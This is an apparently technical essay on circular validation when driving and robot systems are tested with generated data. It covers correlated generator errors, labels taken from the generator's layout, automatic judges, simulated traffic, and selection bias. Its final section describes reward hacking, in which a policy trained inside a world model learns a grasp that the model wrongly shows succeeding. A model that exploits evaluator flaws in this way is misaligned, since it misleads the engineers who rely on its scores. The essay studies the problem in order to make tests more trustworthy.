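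Better generators do not necessarily fail more independently. Suppose both teams fix all the errors on easy types and none on hard ones. The average error rate falls from 5% to 4.1%, but the chance that the test generator shares a given error with the training generator rises from 34% to 41%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, which debugging makes more reliable but may also make more alike. Something similar could happen to driving generators if their developers all work through the same list of visible faults.

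Adding more test generators helps, but it cannot reveal errors that every generator makes. The chance that all the test generators are wrong where the training generator is wrong falls to about 14% with two separately built test generators and about 1% with five. These figures depend on the hard types being only moderately hard. Suppose that every generator misrenders one type in 100, perhaps because no fleet has ever recorded it, and that the other 99 types are equally easy. If the average error rate is still 5%, that one type accounts for a fifth of the training generator's errors, and no number of test generators will reveal them. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar limit for programs that vote. In one of their examples, the voting system's failure probability could not fall below five in a million, however many versions it used.

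Nobody knows $\theta(x)$ for real driving generators, so the 34% is an illustration, not an estimate. Measuring $\theta(x)$ would take many separately built generators and a way to check each one against reality. The model also counts a joint failure whenever both generators get a case wrong, even if they get it wrong in different ways. If one draws the trailer as a suitcase and the other as a second bicycle, the tested system may behave oddly enough for engineers to notice, but they would have no such clue if both generators left the trailer out.

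### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote 18. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

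Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Each got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases.

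Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the expected number would have been about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

In one pair of programs, the Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and the Irvine program failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one in a thousand cases overall. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common.

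Knight and Leveson traced some of the joint failures to gaps in the students' understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the programs' limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave similar answers.

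Some things are hard to generate, such as objects that seldom appear in recordings, thin structures, reflections and glass. Two developers working independently will find the same things hard, for the same reasons.

A second version may still be useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Knight and Leveson also calculated the reliability of groups of three programs that decided by majority vote. These groups were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, but some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Similarly, a model of this kind describes the average result of building a second generator, and a developer's particular pair may be much better or worse.

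### Generators built by different methods

A developer can try to do better than chance by building the test generator in a different way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this case. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, $\theta_A(x)$ for the method behind the training generator and $\theta_B(x)$ for the method behind the test generator. The probability that both are wrong becomes:

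$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. It equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula when each situation is equally hard for both methods.

The earlier example shows how much the overlap in hard types matters. Each method still has ten hard types and 90 easy ones, with the same probabilities, but the hard types may differ between the methods.

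| Hard types that the methods share | Both generators wrong | Test generator wrong, where the training generator is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.69% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.89% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0 | 0.09% | 2% |

If each generator's ten hard types were drawn independently at random from the 100, the two generators would share one on average. If they share none, the test generator is more reliable on the types where the training generator fails than it is overall.

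Littlewood and Miller showed that such better-than-independent behaviour is possible in theory, but relying on it in practice is hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues note that the difficulty patterns were positively correlated in the data from the 27 programs and negatively correlated in a different experiment, which they call rather contrived. They expect that patterns will usually overlap but seldom coincide, so a deliberately different method should normally beat a second attempt with the same one, provided that both methods are equally good.

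That condition matters when the alternative is a crude simulator. Such a simulator might misrender 40% of situation types, independently of the training generator's errors. It would then misrender about 40% of the types that the training generator gets wrong, compared with 34% for a second generator built by the original method. Its other errors would also produce many false alarms. Giving up a lot of accuracy for a little independence therefore makes the test worse.

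The same formula holds for one particular pair of generators if $\theta_A(x)$ is 1 where generator A is wrong and 0 where it is right, and $\theta_B(x)$ is defined the same way for generator B. An engineer could estimate the covariance by checking how each generator handles a sample of real situations. This requires real recordings, because two generators that agree may both be wrong.

### From a new seed to a physics-based simulator

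Both models assume that the teams work separately, but developers of generators often share recordings, pretrained models and code. When they share the driving logs, a single accident of data collection can affect both generators. Suppose that in the worked example, a generator misrenders a hard type whenever the logs happen to contain too few examples of it. Two generators trained on the same logs then fail on the same hard types, and the test generator is also wrong in 82% of the cases where the training generator is wrong, instead of 34%. If the two generators have the same weights, the figure is close to 100%.

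The following table lists possible test generators from the most closely to the least closely related to the training generator.

| Test generator | What it shares with the training generator | Errors it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | Everything | Memorisation of particular training scenes |
| Retrained copy | Architecture and data | Accidental patterns that one copy learned |
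| Different model fine-tuned from the same base | Pretraining | Errors that fine-tuning introduced |
| Different model trained on the same logs | Driving recordings | Errors due to the architecture or the base model |
| Reconstruction of real scenes | Often the fleet and its sensors | Objects that the fleet recorded but the generator omits or distorts |
| Physics-based simulator | Engineers' ideas of what matters on the road | Errors learned from data |

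The order is a rule of thumb, because the best choice depends on where an error comes from. If child trailers are missing from the logs, a model built on the same base but trained on another company's recordings may be a better test generator than an unrelated model trained on the same logs. If the base model gets the motion of braking cars wrong, the unrelated model may be better.

A retrained copy of a generator may not be very independent of the original, even if it learns from different images. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step, on sets of face photographs with no image in common. When the sets were small, each model reproduced faces from its own set. With about 100,000 images in each set, however,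 the two models learned nearly the same function. From the same starting noise, they produced almost the same face, and it was not a copy of a training image.

This result eases worries about memorisation, but it also suggests that a second generator trained on different data may not be independent of the first. A company that split its driving logs in half and trained one generator on each half could end up with two nearly identical generators. The models in the comparison shared an architecture, though, and both sets of photographs came from one collection. The comparison also concerned typical faces. If each half of the logs had only a handful of examples of a situation, the two generators might differ more on it, as the models trained on small sets did. Whether they do so for rare road users is an open question.

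Reconstruction instead uses the camera and lidar recordings of one real drive to build a three-dimensional model of that street, then renders it from the positions the tested car chooses. Because the content is recorded, a trailer that the fleet met once will be in the test, even if a generator trained on thousands of hours of video would not reproduce it. The rendered images become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded path, because the cameras did not record the far sides of objects. Reconstruction also cannot include anything the fleet never met.

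In a physics-based simulator, people specify the geometry, materials and sensor behaviour. Its errors, such as the solid car windows in CARLA, come from simplifications and forgotten objects rather than from statistics. This makes it the most independent generator in the table, unless the training generator also learned from the simulator's output. But its designers may leave out the same unusual objects that data collectors fail to record, because they don't think of them either.

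### Bias that shrinks with distance

There is little direct evidence on how fast shared errors fade as generators become less related. The closest measurement comes from language models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where one model writes the training data for a smaller "student" model and a related model then grades the student's answers. The grader corresponds roughly to the test.

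Li and colleagues compared two students that started from the same small model, Mistral-7B. One learned from answers written by GPT-4o and the other from answers written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two judges, one related to each teacher, then compared the students' answers to the same questions. For each student, Li and colleagues calculated the percentage by which its win rate from the related judge exceeded its average win rate across both judges. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two percentages.

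The score is therefore a relative shift, not a difference in percentage points. If the students are equally good overall, a score of 23.6% means each judge prefers its own related student in about 62% of comparisons, while the other judge prefers that student in about 38%. The third column below shows the other scores converted in the same way.

| Relation between the data-writing model and the judge | Score | Win rate from related and other judge |
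|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's output, with the same instructions | 19.3% | 60% and 40% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's output, with different instructions | 22.3% | 61% and 39% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |

When a model trained on the judge's output generated the training data, the bias was nearly as large as when the judge generated the data itself, even if the second round of data used new instructions. A developer who distils a smaller test generator from the training generator and treats it as a separate model is in a similar position. The bias fell by more than half when the judge was a different model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data from GPT-4o, and almost disappeared when the judge came from an older series, such as GPT-3.5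 Turbo.

The judges from the older series were weaker, which may explain some of this decline, because a judge that often picks the winner almost at random shows little bias. Relatedness also did not predict the bias when the two teachers were GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. The score was near zero even though each judge was the same model as its student's teacher. The figures in the table come from one student model and one pair of teachers, so the gaps between them could be quite different with other models.

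The bias also concerns taste more than fact. It was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Detecting a pedestrian is more like answering a mathematical question, and a generator's failure to draw trailers is not a matter of style. The experiment supports the idea that a shared origin can inflate a score and that more distance between the models reduces the effect, but a driving developer can't use it to determine how much distance is enough.

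Li and colleagues replaced part of the students' training data with text written by people or by other models. The bias rose with the share of data from the related model, and there was no threshold below which it vanished. This result may carry over to autonomous systems, in which case mixing real recordings into the training data would reduce circularity gradually, without ever making the test independent.

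Work on language models also shows a danger in combining several tests. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) have models from different companies write questions, answer them and grade one another. They report that a varied panel of judges matters more than a large one, which fits the covariance formula. Their method also gives less weight to a judge that disagrees with the rest. This is sensible if disagreement usually means a faulty judge, but if the other generators share a blind spot, it would reduce the influence of the one that draws child trailers correctly.

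### Testing a driving system in two simulators

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used two simulators, which they call "digital siblings", to test three neural networks that steer a car to keep it in its lane. BeamNG models the car as a flexible body of masses and springs, while a simulator from the education company Udacity treats it as rigid.

The procedure has four steps.

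1. A search algorithm creates roads in each simulator and looks for ones on which the car leaves its lane.
2. Each simulator then runs the roads created for the other, so that both have run the same tests.
3. The engineers group the roads by their number of turns and the sharpness of their bends, and calculate how often the car fails in each group.
4. They multiply the two failure rates for each group, so the combined rate is high only if both simulators show failures.

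The reference was a third simulator, a detailed model of a 1:16-scale electric car. The first two simulators' combined result predicted failures in the reference better than either did alone. This is evidence that two simulators can correct for each other's flaws, as one would expect from Littlewood and Miller's formula when the simulators' physics differ.

The study by Biagiola and colleagues doesn't show how much a second simulator helps against circular validation. Its reference was also a simulator, though earlier work had found that the networks steered similarly in that simulator and in the physical car. More importantly, the driving networks were trained on equal numbers of images from all three simulators, so no test used a simulator that was absent from the training data.

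The rule for combining results suits the aim of Biagiola and colleagues, who wanted to spend a limited budget for physical tests on the failures most likely to be real. Under this rule, if the car leaves the road every time in BeamNG and never in Udacity's simulator, the combined failure rate is zero. A developer looking for shared blind spots needs the opposite rule, because the failures that only one generator reveals are the ones a circular test would miss. Engineers should investigate a failure in either generator and accept that some will turn out to be faults of the simulation.

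In a second version of the experiment, a learned model made the images from each simulator look like photographs. Each simulator had its own model, but all of these models had the same design and learned from photographs of a single test track. Adding the same kind of generator to two simulators with different physics can thus give them a common source of error. This matters as more developers use generators to make conventional simulations look realistic.

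### The inverse crime and the identical twin

Researchers in medical imaging and geophysics often have to solve inverse problems, in which they work out a hidden cause from its effects, such as the shape of a tumour from the way it scatters sound. To test a method, they choose a known object, simulate the measurements it would produce and see whether the method recovers the object. If they use the same model to simulate the measurements and to interpret them, they commit what Colton and Kress named an "inverse crime" in their textbook *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory* (1992).

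A simple case shows why the result is too good. Let $x$ be the hidden quantity, $A$ the real relation between it and the measurement, and $A_h$ the researchers' approximate model of that relation. If the model can be inverted, the estimate from a real measurement is:

$$\hat{x} = A_h^{-1} A x = x + A_h^{-1}(A - A_h)\,x$$

The last term is the error due to the imperfect model. When the researchers also simulate the measurement with $A_h$, the term disappears and the method recovers $x$ exactly. Suppose a real instrument reads 1.1 for each unit of the hidden quantity, while the model uses 1.0. For a true value of 10, the instrument reads 11 and the method returns 11, an error of 10%. In the simulated test, the reading is 10 and the method returns 10, with no error.

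The usual precaution is to simulate the measurements on a finer grid or with a different numerical method, and to add noise. This exposes errors that come from the grid, but if the equations leave out a physical effect, both calculations will too. A finer grid is thus like a retrained copy of a generator. To find errors in the equations, researchers also measure physical objects with known contents.

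Weather forecasters have a similar problem when they want to know whether a new satellite would improve forecasts before anyone builds it. They let a weather model run freely for several weeks or months and treat the result as the true weather. From this they calculate what the satellite would have observed, feed those observations to a forecasting system and compare its forecasts with the "true" weather. If the forecasting system uses the same model that produced the "true" weather, forecasters call the experiment an identical twin. The forecasts in such an experiment have errors from the starting conditions but none from faulty physics, so they tend to look better than real forecasts, and the estimated value of the satellite can be wrong.

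Forecasters respond in two ways. They produce the simulated truth with a different model, or at least a substantially different version of the same one, and they calibrate the experiment against real observations. To calibrate it, they remove an existing instrument's data from the real forecasting system and measure how much the forecasts deteriorate, then do the same in the simulated experiment. If the losses differ, they adjust the simulated observations, for example by adding more realistic errors, until the losses roughly agree. They rely on the experiment's results for the new satellite only after this calibration.

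A developer of driving software could do the same with two earlier versions whose difference in performance on real roads is already known. If the test generator shows a much larger or smaller difference, its results for the next version deserve little trust. Even if the generator passes, the check covers only the kinds of situation that both versions met on real roads. If neither version came across a child trailer, the test generator could leave trailers out and still reproduce the difference exactly.

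## Labels, judges and simulated traffic that share the generator's errors

A test can be circular even when its images come from an unrelated generator and look right. The score also depends on the labels, the judge that decides whether a run succeeded and, if the system under test is a policy, how the other road users behave. Developers often use the same label source, judge or traffic model in training and testing, so its errors affect both.

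### Labels copied from the generator's instructions

Human annotators label a real image by looking at it. Developers can skip this step with a generated image because they give the generator a layout, which specifies the class and position of each object, usually as a bounding box. The layout then becomes the label. If the generator leaves out a pedestrian that was in the layout, the label still includes that pedestrian.

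*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, adds objects to recorded driving scenes. In one experiment, the model planned all its edits in advance and got no feedback on the results. Of 1,248 attempts to insert an object, 117 (9%) changed nothing in the target area, yet the software accepted them. In one scene, the software kept the box labelling a pedestrian that had never been drawn. The main version of the system guards against this by showing the model the result of each edit. It also has a second vision-language model locate the new object in the finished image, and fits the label to what that model finds.

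When a training label marks a pedestrian that is missing from the image, the detector is trained to report someone on empty road. It can learn to do this from whatever tends to surround the missing pedestrians, such as a crossing or a smudge left by the generator. If the test labels come from the same process, these false detections then count as correct.

Suppose that 9% of the labelled pedestrians in a generated test are missing from the images. One detector finds 98% of the pedestrians who are present and reports none of the missing ones. Another finds only 96% of those present but has learned to report 80% of the missing ones. Their measured recalls are:

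$$0.91 \times 0.98 = 0.892 \qquad 0.91 \times 0.96 + 0.09 \times 0.80 = 0.946$$

The second detector scores more than five points higher on the test. On a real street, it would miss twice as many pedestrians as the first and might make the car brake for people who aren't there.

Small objects are especially likely to be missing from generated images. Jeong, You and Kim (2026) measured this in *TOGBench*, using aerial images in which the vehicles, ships and people have a median size of about 12 pixels. They gave the layouts of 500 real scenes to a generator built on the image model FLUX.1-dev, then ran three object detectors on both the real and the generated images. The detectors found an object in the requested place 36% less often in the generated images than in the real ones. Because the figure is relative to real images, it largely excludes objects the detectors would have missed anyway.

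The shortfall comes partly from how the generator learns. The requested objects covered only about 1.5% of the image area, so they made up about 1.5% of the weight in the training loss. When Jeong and colleagues tripled the weight of those areas, raising their share to about 4.4%, the shortfall dropped from 36% to 19%. A distant pedestrian in a car's camera image may also be only a few pixels wide, but the shortfall for driving generators could be quite different.

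A label can also be wrong about an object that is present, as with CARLA's oversized vehicle boxes. Marcus and colleagues found that a detector trained with the original boxes scored better on CARLA's own test scans than detectors trained with shrunken ones. They expected this because the size of the original boxes doesn't depend on how much of a vehicle is visible, which makes it easier to predict. A developer who relied on the circular test would have kept the labels that are worse for real scans.

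### Filtering with an existing detector

Many developers check the labels with a pretrained detector. *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection* (2026), which generates drone images, keeps a label only if the detector finds a matching object with enough confidence. Others use a detector to produce the labels. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) does this with OWL-v2, a general-purpose detector.

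The filter removes many labels for objects that the generator never drew. But when the detector finds nothing, it may have missed an object that the generator did draw. The filter treats both cases alike, so it also removes the examples that are hardest for the detector.

Suppose the generator in the earlier pedestrian example now draws the unusual outlines, for 50 of every 1,000 pedestrians. The filtering detector finds 98% of ordinary pedestrians and 40% of unusual ones, so it confirms 931 ordinary pedestrians and 20 unusual ones. The unusual share of the labelled pedestrians falls from 5% to 2.1%. If the developer then tests the same detector on the filtered set, its recall is 100%, compared with 95.1% before filtering. A different detector's recall rises less, by an amount that depends on how many of the same pedestrians it misses.

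The drone method removes the label but keeps the image, which adds another error. The 30 unusual pedestrians that the detector missed are still in the pictures as unlabelled background. A new detector trained on these pictures learns to ignore such people. If the pictures are used as a test, a detector that correctly finds all 30 is scored as making 30 false alarms.

Filtering may still be worthwhile for training data, where missing objects can do more harm than losing a few examples. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* also finds that mixing in real data reduces the problems caused by poor labels. A fully generated test has no real labels to dilute the bad ones, so people need to check what the filter rejects, which in the example is only 49 labels in 1,000. The pipeline in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes a check of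 this kind. It labels vehicles with the detector GroundingDINO, keeps detections above a confidence of 0.35, and relies on visual inspection to correct false and missing ones. The inspection is sensible because the project's own detector is meant to cope with camouflage, and an existing detector is likely to miss camouflaged vehicles.

### Automatic judges of generated rollouts

In a conventional simulator, software can use the objects' exact positions to check whether the robot moved a cup. A video world model may return only images, so a person or another model has to judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. People can't watch thousands of rollouts an hour, so developers use a vision-language model or a learned success classifier. This judge receives the instruction and some or all of the frames, and returns a verdict or a score.

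The judge can read a generated video correctly and still be wrong about what would happen in reality. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, warn that a world model can generate a plausible future and still get contact wrong or make objects vanish. Suppose a robot closes its gripper just beside a cup. In reality the cup stays on the table, but a world model that learned mostly from successful grasps may show it rising with the gripper. A judge that reads this video correctly will score the failed grasp as a success.

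If a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 real trials and the world model shows 10 of the 40 failures as successes, a judge that labels every video correctly will give a success rate of 70%. A judge that also rejects physically impossible lifts could lower the figure towards 60%. This is less likely if the judge was trained on the same world model's videos, because a cup that jumps into the gripper will then look like a normal success. A judge built on the same base model as the world model may have a similar weakness, much as judges in the preference leakage experiments favoured student models related to them. If the developer also used the judge to reward the policy in training, the policy may have learned to produce the outcomes that the judge wrongly accepts.

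Developers can have people watch a sample of the rollouts and count how often they agree with the judge. A high rate of agreement can mean little, because if 90% of rollouts show a success, a judge that labels every rollout a success agrees with people 90% of the time. Five disagreements in 100 may largely cancel out, or they may all be false successes and raise the score by five points. It is therefore more useful to report how often the judge labels failures as successes and how often it labels successes as failures. Even perfect agreement shows only that the judge labels the videos as people do, and both may be wrong if a generated video shows the robot lifting a cup that it would fail to lift in reality. To find such errors, engineers have to repeat the same actions on a real robot.

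Jeong and colleagues' aerial images show how poorly automatic scores can measure what a developer needs to know. Besides their detector-based measure, they calculated CLIPScore, which rates how well an image matches its caption, and PickScore, which predicts which image people would prefer.

| Generator | Shortfall in objects found where requested | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 97% | 0.260 | 23.2 |
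| Caption and layout | 36% | 0.259 | 22.2 |
| Caption and layout, with both of their improvements | 15% | 0.254 | 21.9 |

The first generator received no positions, so its shortfall was expected. But both automatic scores ranked it first and ranked the generator that best followed the layout last. Both scores use images shrunk to 224 pixels, which reduces a 12-pixel object in these images to about three pixels. A vision-language judge that shrinks its video frames could overlook a dropped screw for the same reason. The comparison used still images, with object detectors rather than human raters as the reference, so it doesn't show how often a judge of robot rollouts agrees with people.

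### Traffic that drives like the planner

For a driving policy, the test also needs other road users. The nuPlan benchmark, which draws its scenes from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, can replay the recorded traffic or let vehicles react to the car under test. The reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

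Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver wants, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the gap the driver wants. The constant $a$ is the maximum acceleration, and $\delta$ controls how it tapers off near the desired speed. On an empty road the car accelerates until it reaches $v_0$, and it brakes when the gap gets too small. The formula includes only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so an IDM car does not react to a neighbouring vehicle that is about to merge. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react at all. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

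PDM-Closed, the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, drives using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which also controls the test traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) explains that the planner generates 15 IDM trajectories with different target speeds and predicts the other vehicles' positions over four seconds, assuming constant velocity. It then scores each trajectory for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and follows the one with the best score. This scoring method closely resembles the benchmark's own.

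Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced the IDM traffic with SMART, a learned model that they trained on nuPlan's recordings of human driving. Every half second, SMART predicts each vehicle's next movement from the positions of all the nearby traffic. It reproduced recorded paths with an average error of 0.75 metres over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM. They then reran 13 planners on the standard set of scenes, Val14. The scores run from 0 to 100, and these are some of them:

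| Planner | How it works | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | Rules | 77 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO | Imitation of human driving, plus rules | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 51 | 43 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning in IDM traffic | 93 | 90 |

Twelve of the 13 planners scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic. But the planners that drive by IDM did not lose the most. Rule-based planners lost an average of 2 points, while pure imitation planners, which have no link to IDM, lost 5.2. Much of the score inflation in IDM traffic seems to come from passive drivers that leave large gaps, which helps any planner. The ranking changed little. CaRL moved from a three-way tie into first place, and most of the others kept their order.

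Sharing IDM can even lower a planner's score. When an IDM planner drives among IDM cars, neither accounts for vehicles in the next lane, so they collide or brake abruptly when one changes lanes. Replacing the IDM traffic with SMART traffic raised the IDM planner's score by about 12 points in scenes where it passes a pick-up zone. The test reveals this kind of shared fault because the planner and the traffic interact, whereas it would not reveal an object that both generators leave out.

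*nuPlan-R* (2025) also replaced IDM, using a diffusion model to control the traffic, but got a different ranking. Both studies had nearly the same scores in IDM traffic on the Test14-hard scenes, so the differences between the learned traffic models are easy to see.

| Planner | IDM, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART | IDM, *nuPlan-R* | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
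| IDM planner | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Replay of the recorded human | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by 16 points in SMART traffic but trails it by six in the diffusion model's traffic. At least one of the two models must therefore give the wrong ranking for real roads, and more simulation with either model won't show which. The choice of scenes also favours some planners over others. Test14-hard contains the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100 candidates, on which PDM-Closed scored lowest, so its scenes are hard for that planner but not necessarily for others. Some researchers now report results from several kinds of traffic side by side, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with replayed, IDM and SMART vehicles.

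### Policies that trained with the test traffic

The link is closer when the policy has trained in the same simulated traffic used to test it. CaRL trained with IDM cars and lost only three points on Val14 when SMART replaced them, but in lane changes through dense traffic its score fell from 66 to 29. That second result comes from ten scenes, and several planners that had not trained with IDM cars lost even more, so training with IDM traffic can explain only part of the fall. Imitation planners can instead have difficulty with IDM traffic. *CaRL* (2025) notes that they learn from recorded traffic, which doesn't react to them as IDM cars do.

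Distelzweig and colleagues trained a planner for up to 100 billion steps by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a scene, and then tested it in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. The planner caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any stage of training, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars and did not improve steadily with more training.

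Their overall scores allow an estimate of how much of the gap comes from familiarity. The self-play planner scored 59.5 in its own traffic and 46.7 in IDM traffic, a difference of 12.8 points. Three other planners, which had never trained with the self-play traffic, also scored 5.1 to 5.6 points higher in it, so that traffic is somewhat easier for planners in general. That leaves about seven points as the advantage of having trained with the test traffic. The estimate is rough because easier traffic may not help every planner equally.

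### Realistic traffic that reacts badly

More realistic traffic may not solve the problem, because the usual measure of realism does not test how a traffic model reacts to a driver it does not control. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models, compares simulated speeds, distances and collisions with recorded ones while the model controls every vehicle. In training or testing, however, the policy controls one of the cars, and the model has to react to it.

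In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) imitated this situation by making one car follow its recorded path while the model controlled the rest. They compared the realism of 4,393 sampled scenes with and without the fixed car. The model GUMP had a higher standard realism score than TrafficBots V1.5 (0.702 to 0.662), but it reacted worse to the fixed car. GUMP's realism fell by more than 0.05 in 36% of scenes, compared with 17% for TrafficBots.

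The fixed car affected SMART in fewer than 1% of scenes, which is reassuring for the nuPlan results. SMART also had the highest realism score, 0.746, so a high score is not a bad sign in itself. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to training. GUMP and TrafficBots learned by controlling all the vehicles at once, so their simulations could depend on each car fitting in with the others, while SMART learned from recorded movements. When TrafficBots trained with a random 10% of vehicles following their recorded paths, the share of affected scenes fell from 17% to 7%, and its realism score hardly changed.

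In one scene, the recorded car stops at a yellow light and TrafficBots drives the simulated car behind into it. Schofield and colleagues did not train a policy in this traffic, but they warn that a policy trained in it could learn from such collisions not to stop at junctions. If the test used the same traffic, that policy would avoid the collision and score higher than one that stops.

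## Policies that exploit the world model they are tested in

Training a policy inside a world model threatens the validity of a test more than training on a fixed synthetic dataset does. In a fixed dataset, the generator alone determines how many scenes are wrong, so a perception model may learn those errors but can't make them more common. In a world model, the policy's actions determine what it sees next, and training makes high-reward actions more frequent. When the world model wrongly shows an action succeeding, training leads the policy to repeat that action, and a test in the same world model counts every false success towards the score.

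### How a small error grows during training

Suppose a robot has two ways of picking up a cup. A careful grasp succeeds 60% of the time, both in reality and in the world model. In a sloppy grasp, the gripper closes just beside the cup. This never works in reality, but in the world model the cup jumps into the gripper 90% of the time. Before training, the policy uses the careful grasp in 95% of attempts and the sloppy one in 5%. Its success rates are:

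$$\text{world model: } 0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.615 \qquad \text{reality: } 0.95 \times 0.60 = 0.57$$

The inflation is 4.5 percentage points, and an engineer who checked the world model at this stage would find it fairly accurate. But the sloppy grasp earns more reward, so training makes it more common. Once the policy uses it in 95% of attempts, the success rates are:

$$\text{world model: } 0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.885 \qquad \text{reality: } 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.03$$

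The inflation is now 85.5 points, although the world model has not changed. When engineers check the model's accuracy using one policy, the result applies only to that policy's behaviour.

Some training methods give rare false successes extra weight. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which several of the robot studies below use, runs the policy several times, compares each run's reward with the group's average, and makes the actions in above-average runs more likely. In a common version, the size of the change depends on how many standard deviations a run lies above the average. If a group of eight runs has only one success, and that success is false, it lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If four of the eight succeed, each success lies only 0.9 above.

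Training also moves the policy away from the situations where the world model is most accurate. Developers usually train a world model on recordings of people or of an earlier policy, and the new policy gradually takes actions that are rare in those recordings. Chen, Liu and colleagues at Peking University measured the effect of such actions in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), using six world models trained on expert demonstrations. They gave the models sequences of robot actions, ran the same actions in the physics simulator RoboTwin, and compared the paths of the robot's hands. All six models did worse on actions outside the demonstrations. The error in the hands' paths, which combines position and rotation, rose by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres. The share of videos with obvious visual faults, such as a broken or vanishing arm, rose by roughly 3 to 7 percentage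 points.

### Choosing the best of several policies

A developer can get an inflated score without training anything in the world model, just by using it to choose between policies. Suppose ten policies each succeed in 70% of real attempts. The world model's estimates of their success rates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developer runs enough rollouts to make random variation negligible.

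Suppose ten policies each have a true score of 70%, and the world model adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest score is no better than the other nine; its score just has the largest upward error. On average, the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected highest score is 77.7%, or 7.7 points too high. With 100 policies, the largest draw lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the expected highest score is 12.5 points too high.

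To see why new random seeds don't help, write the score of policy $i$ in a test with seed $s$ as:

$$\text{score}_{i,s} = r_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{i,s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the policy's real success rate, $b_i$ is the world model's error for that policy, and $\varepsilon_{i,s}$ is the random variation between rollouts. A new seed changes only $\varepsilon_{i,s}$, so if the developer reruns the winning policy with fresh seeds, it will score about 77.7% again, which looks like confirmation.

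A second world model has its own error for each policy. If the errors of both models are normal with the same standard deviation and a correlation of $\rho$, the second model overrates the winner by $\rho$ times as much as the first, on average. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the inflation remains:

| Policies compared | Same model, new seeds | Second model, correlation 0.5 | Second model, independent errors |
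|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points | 0 |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 8.1 points | 0 |

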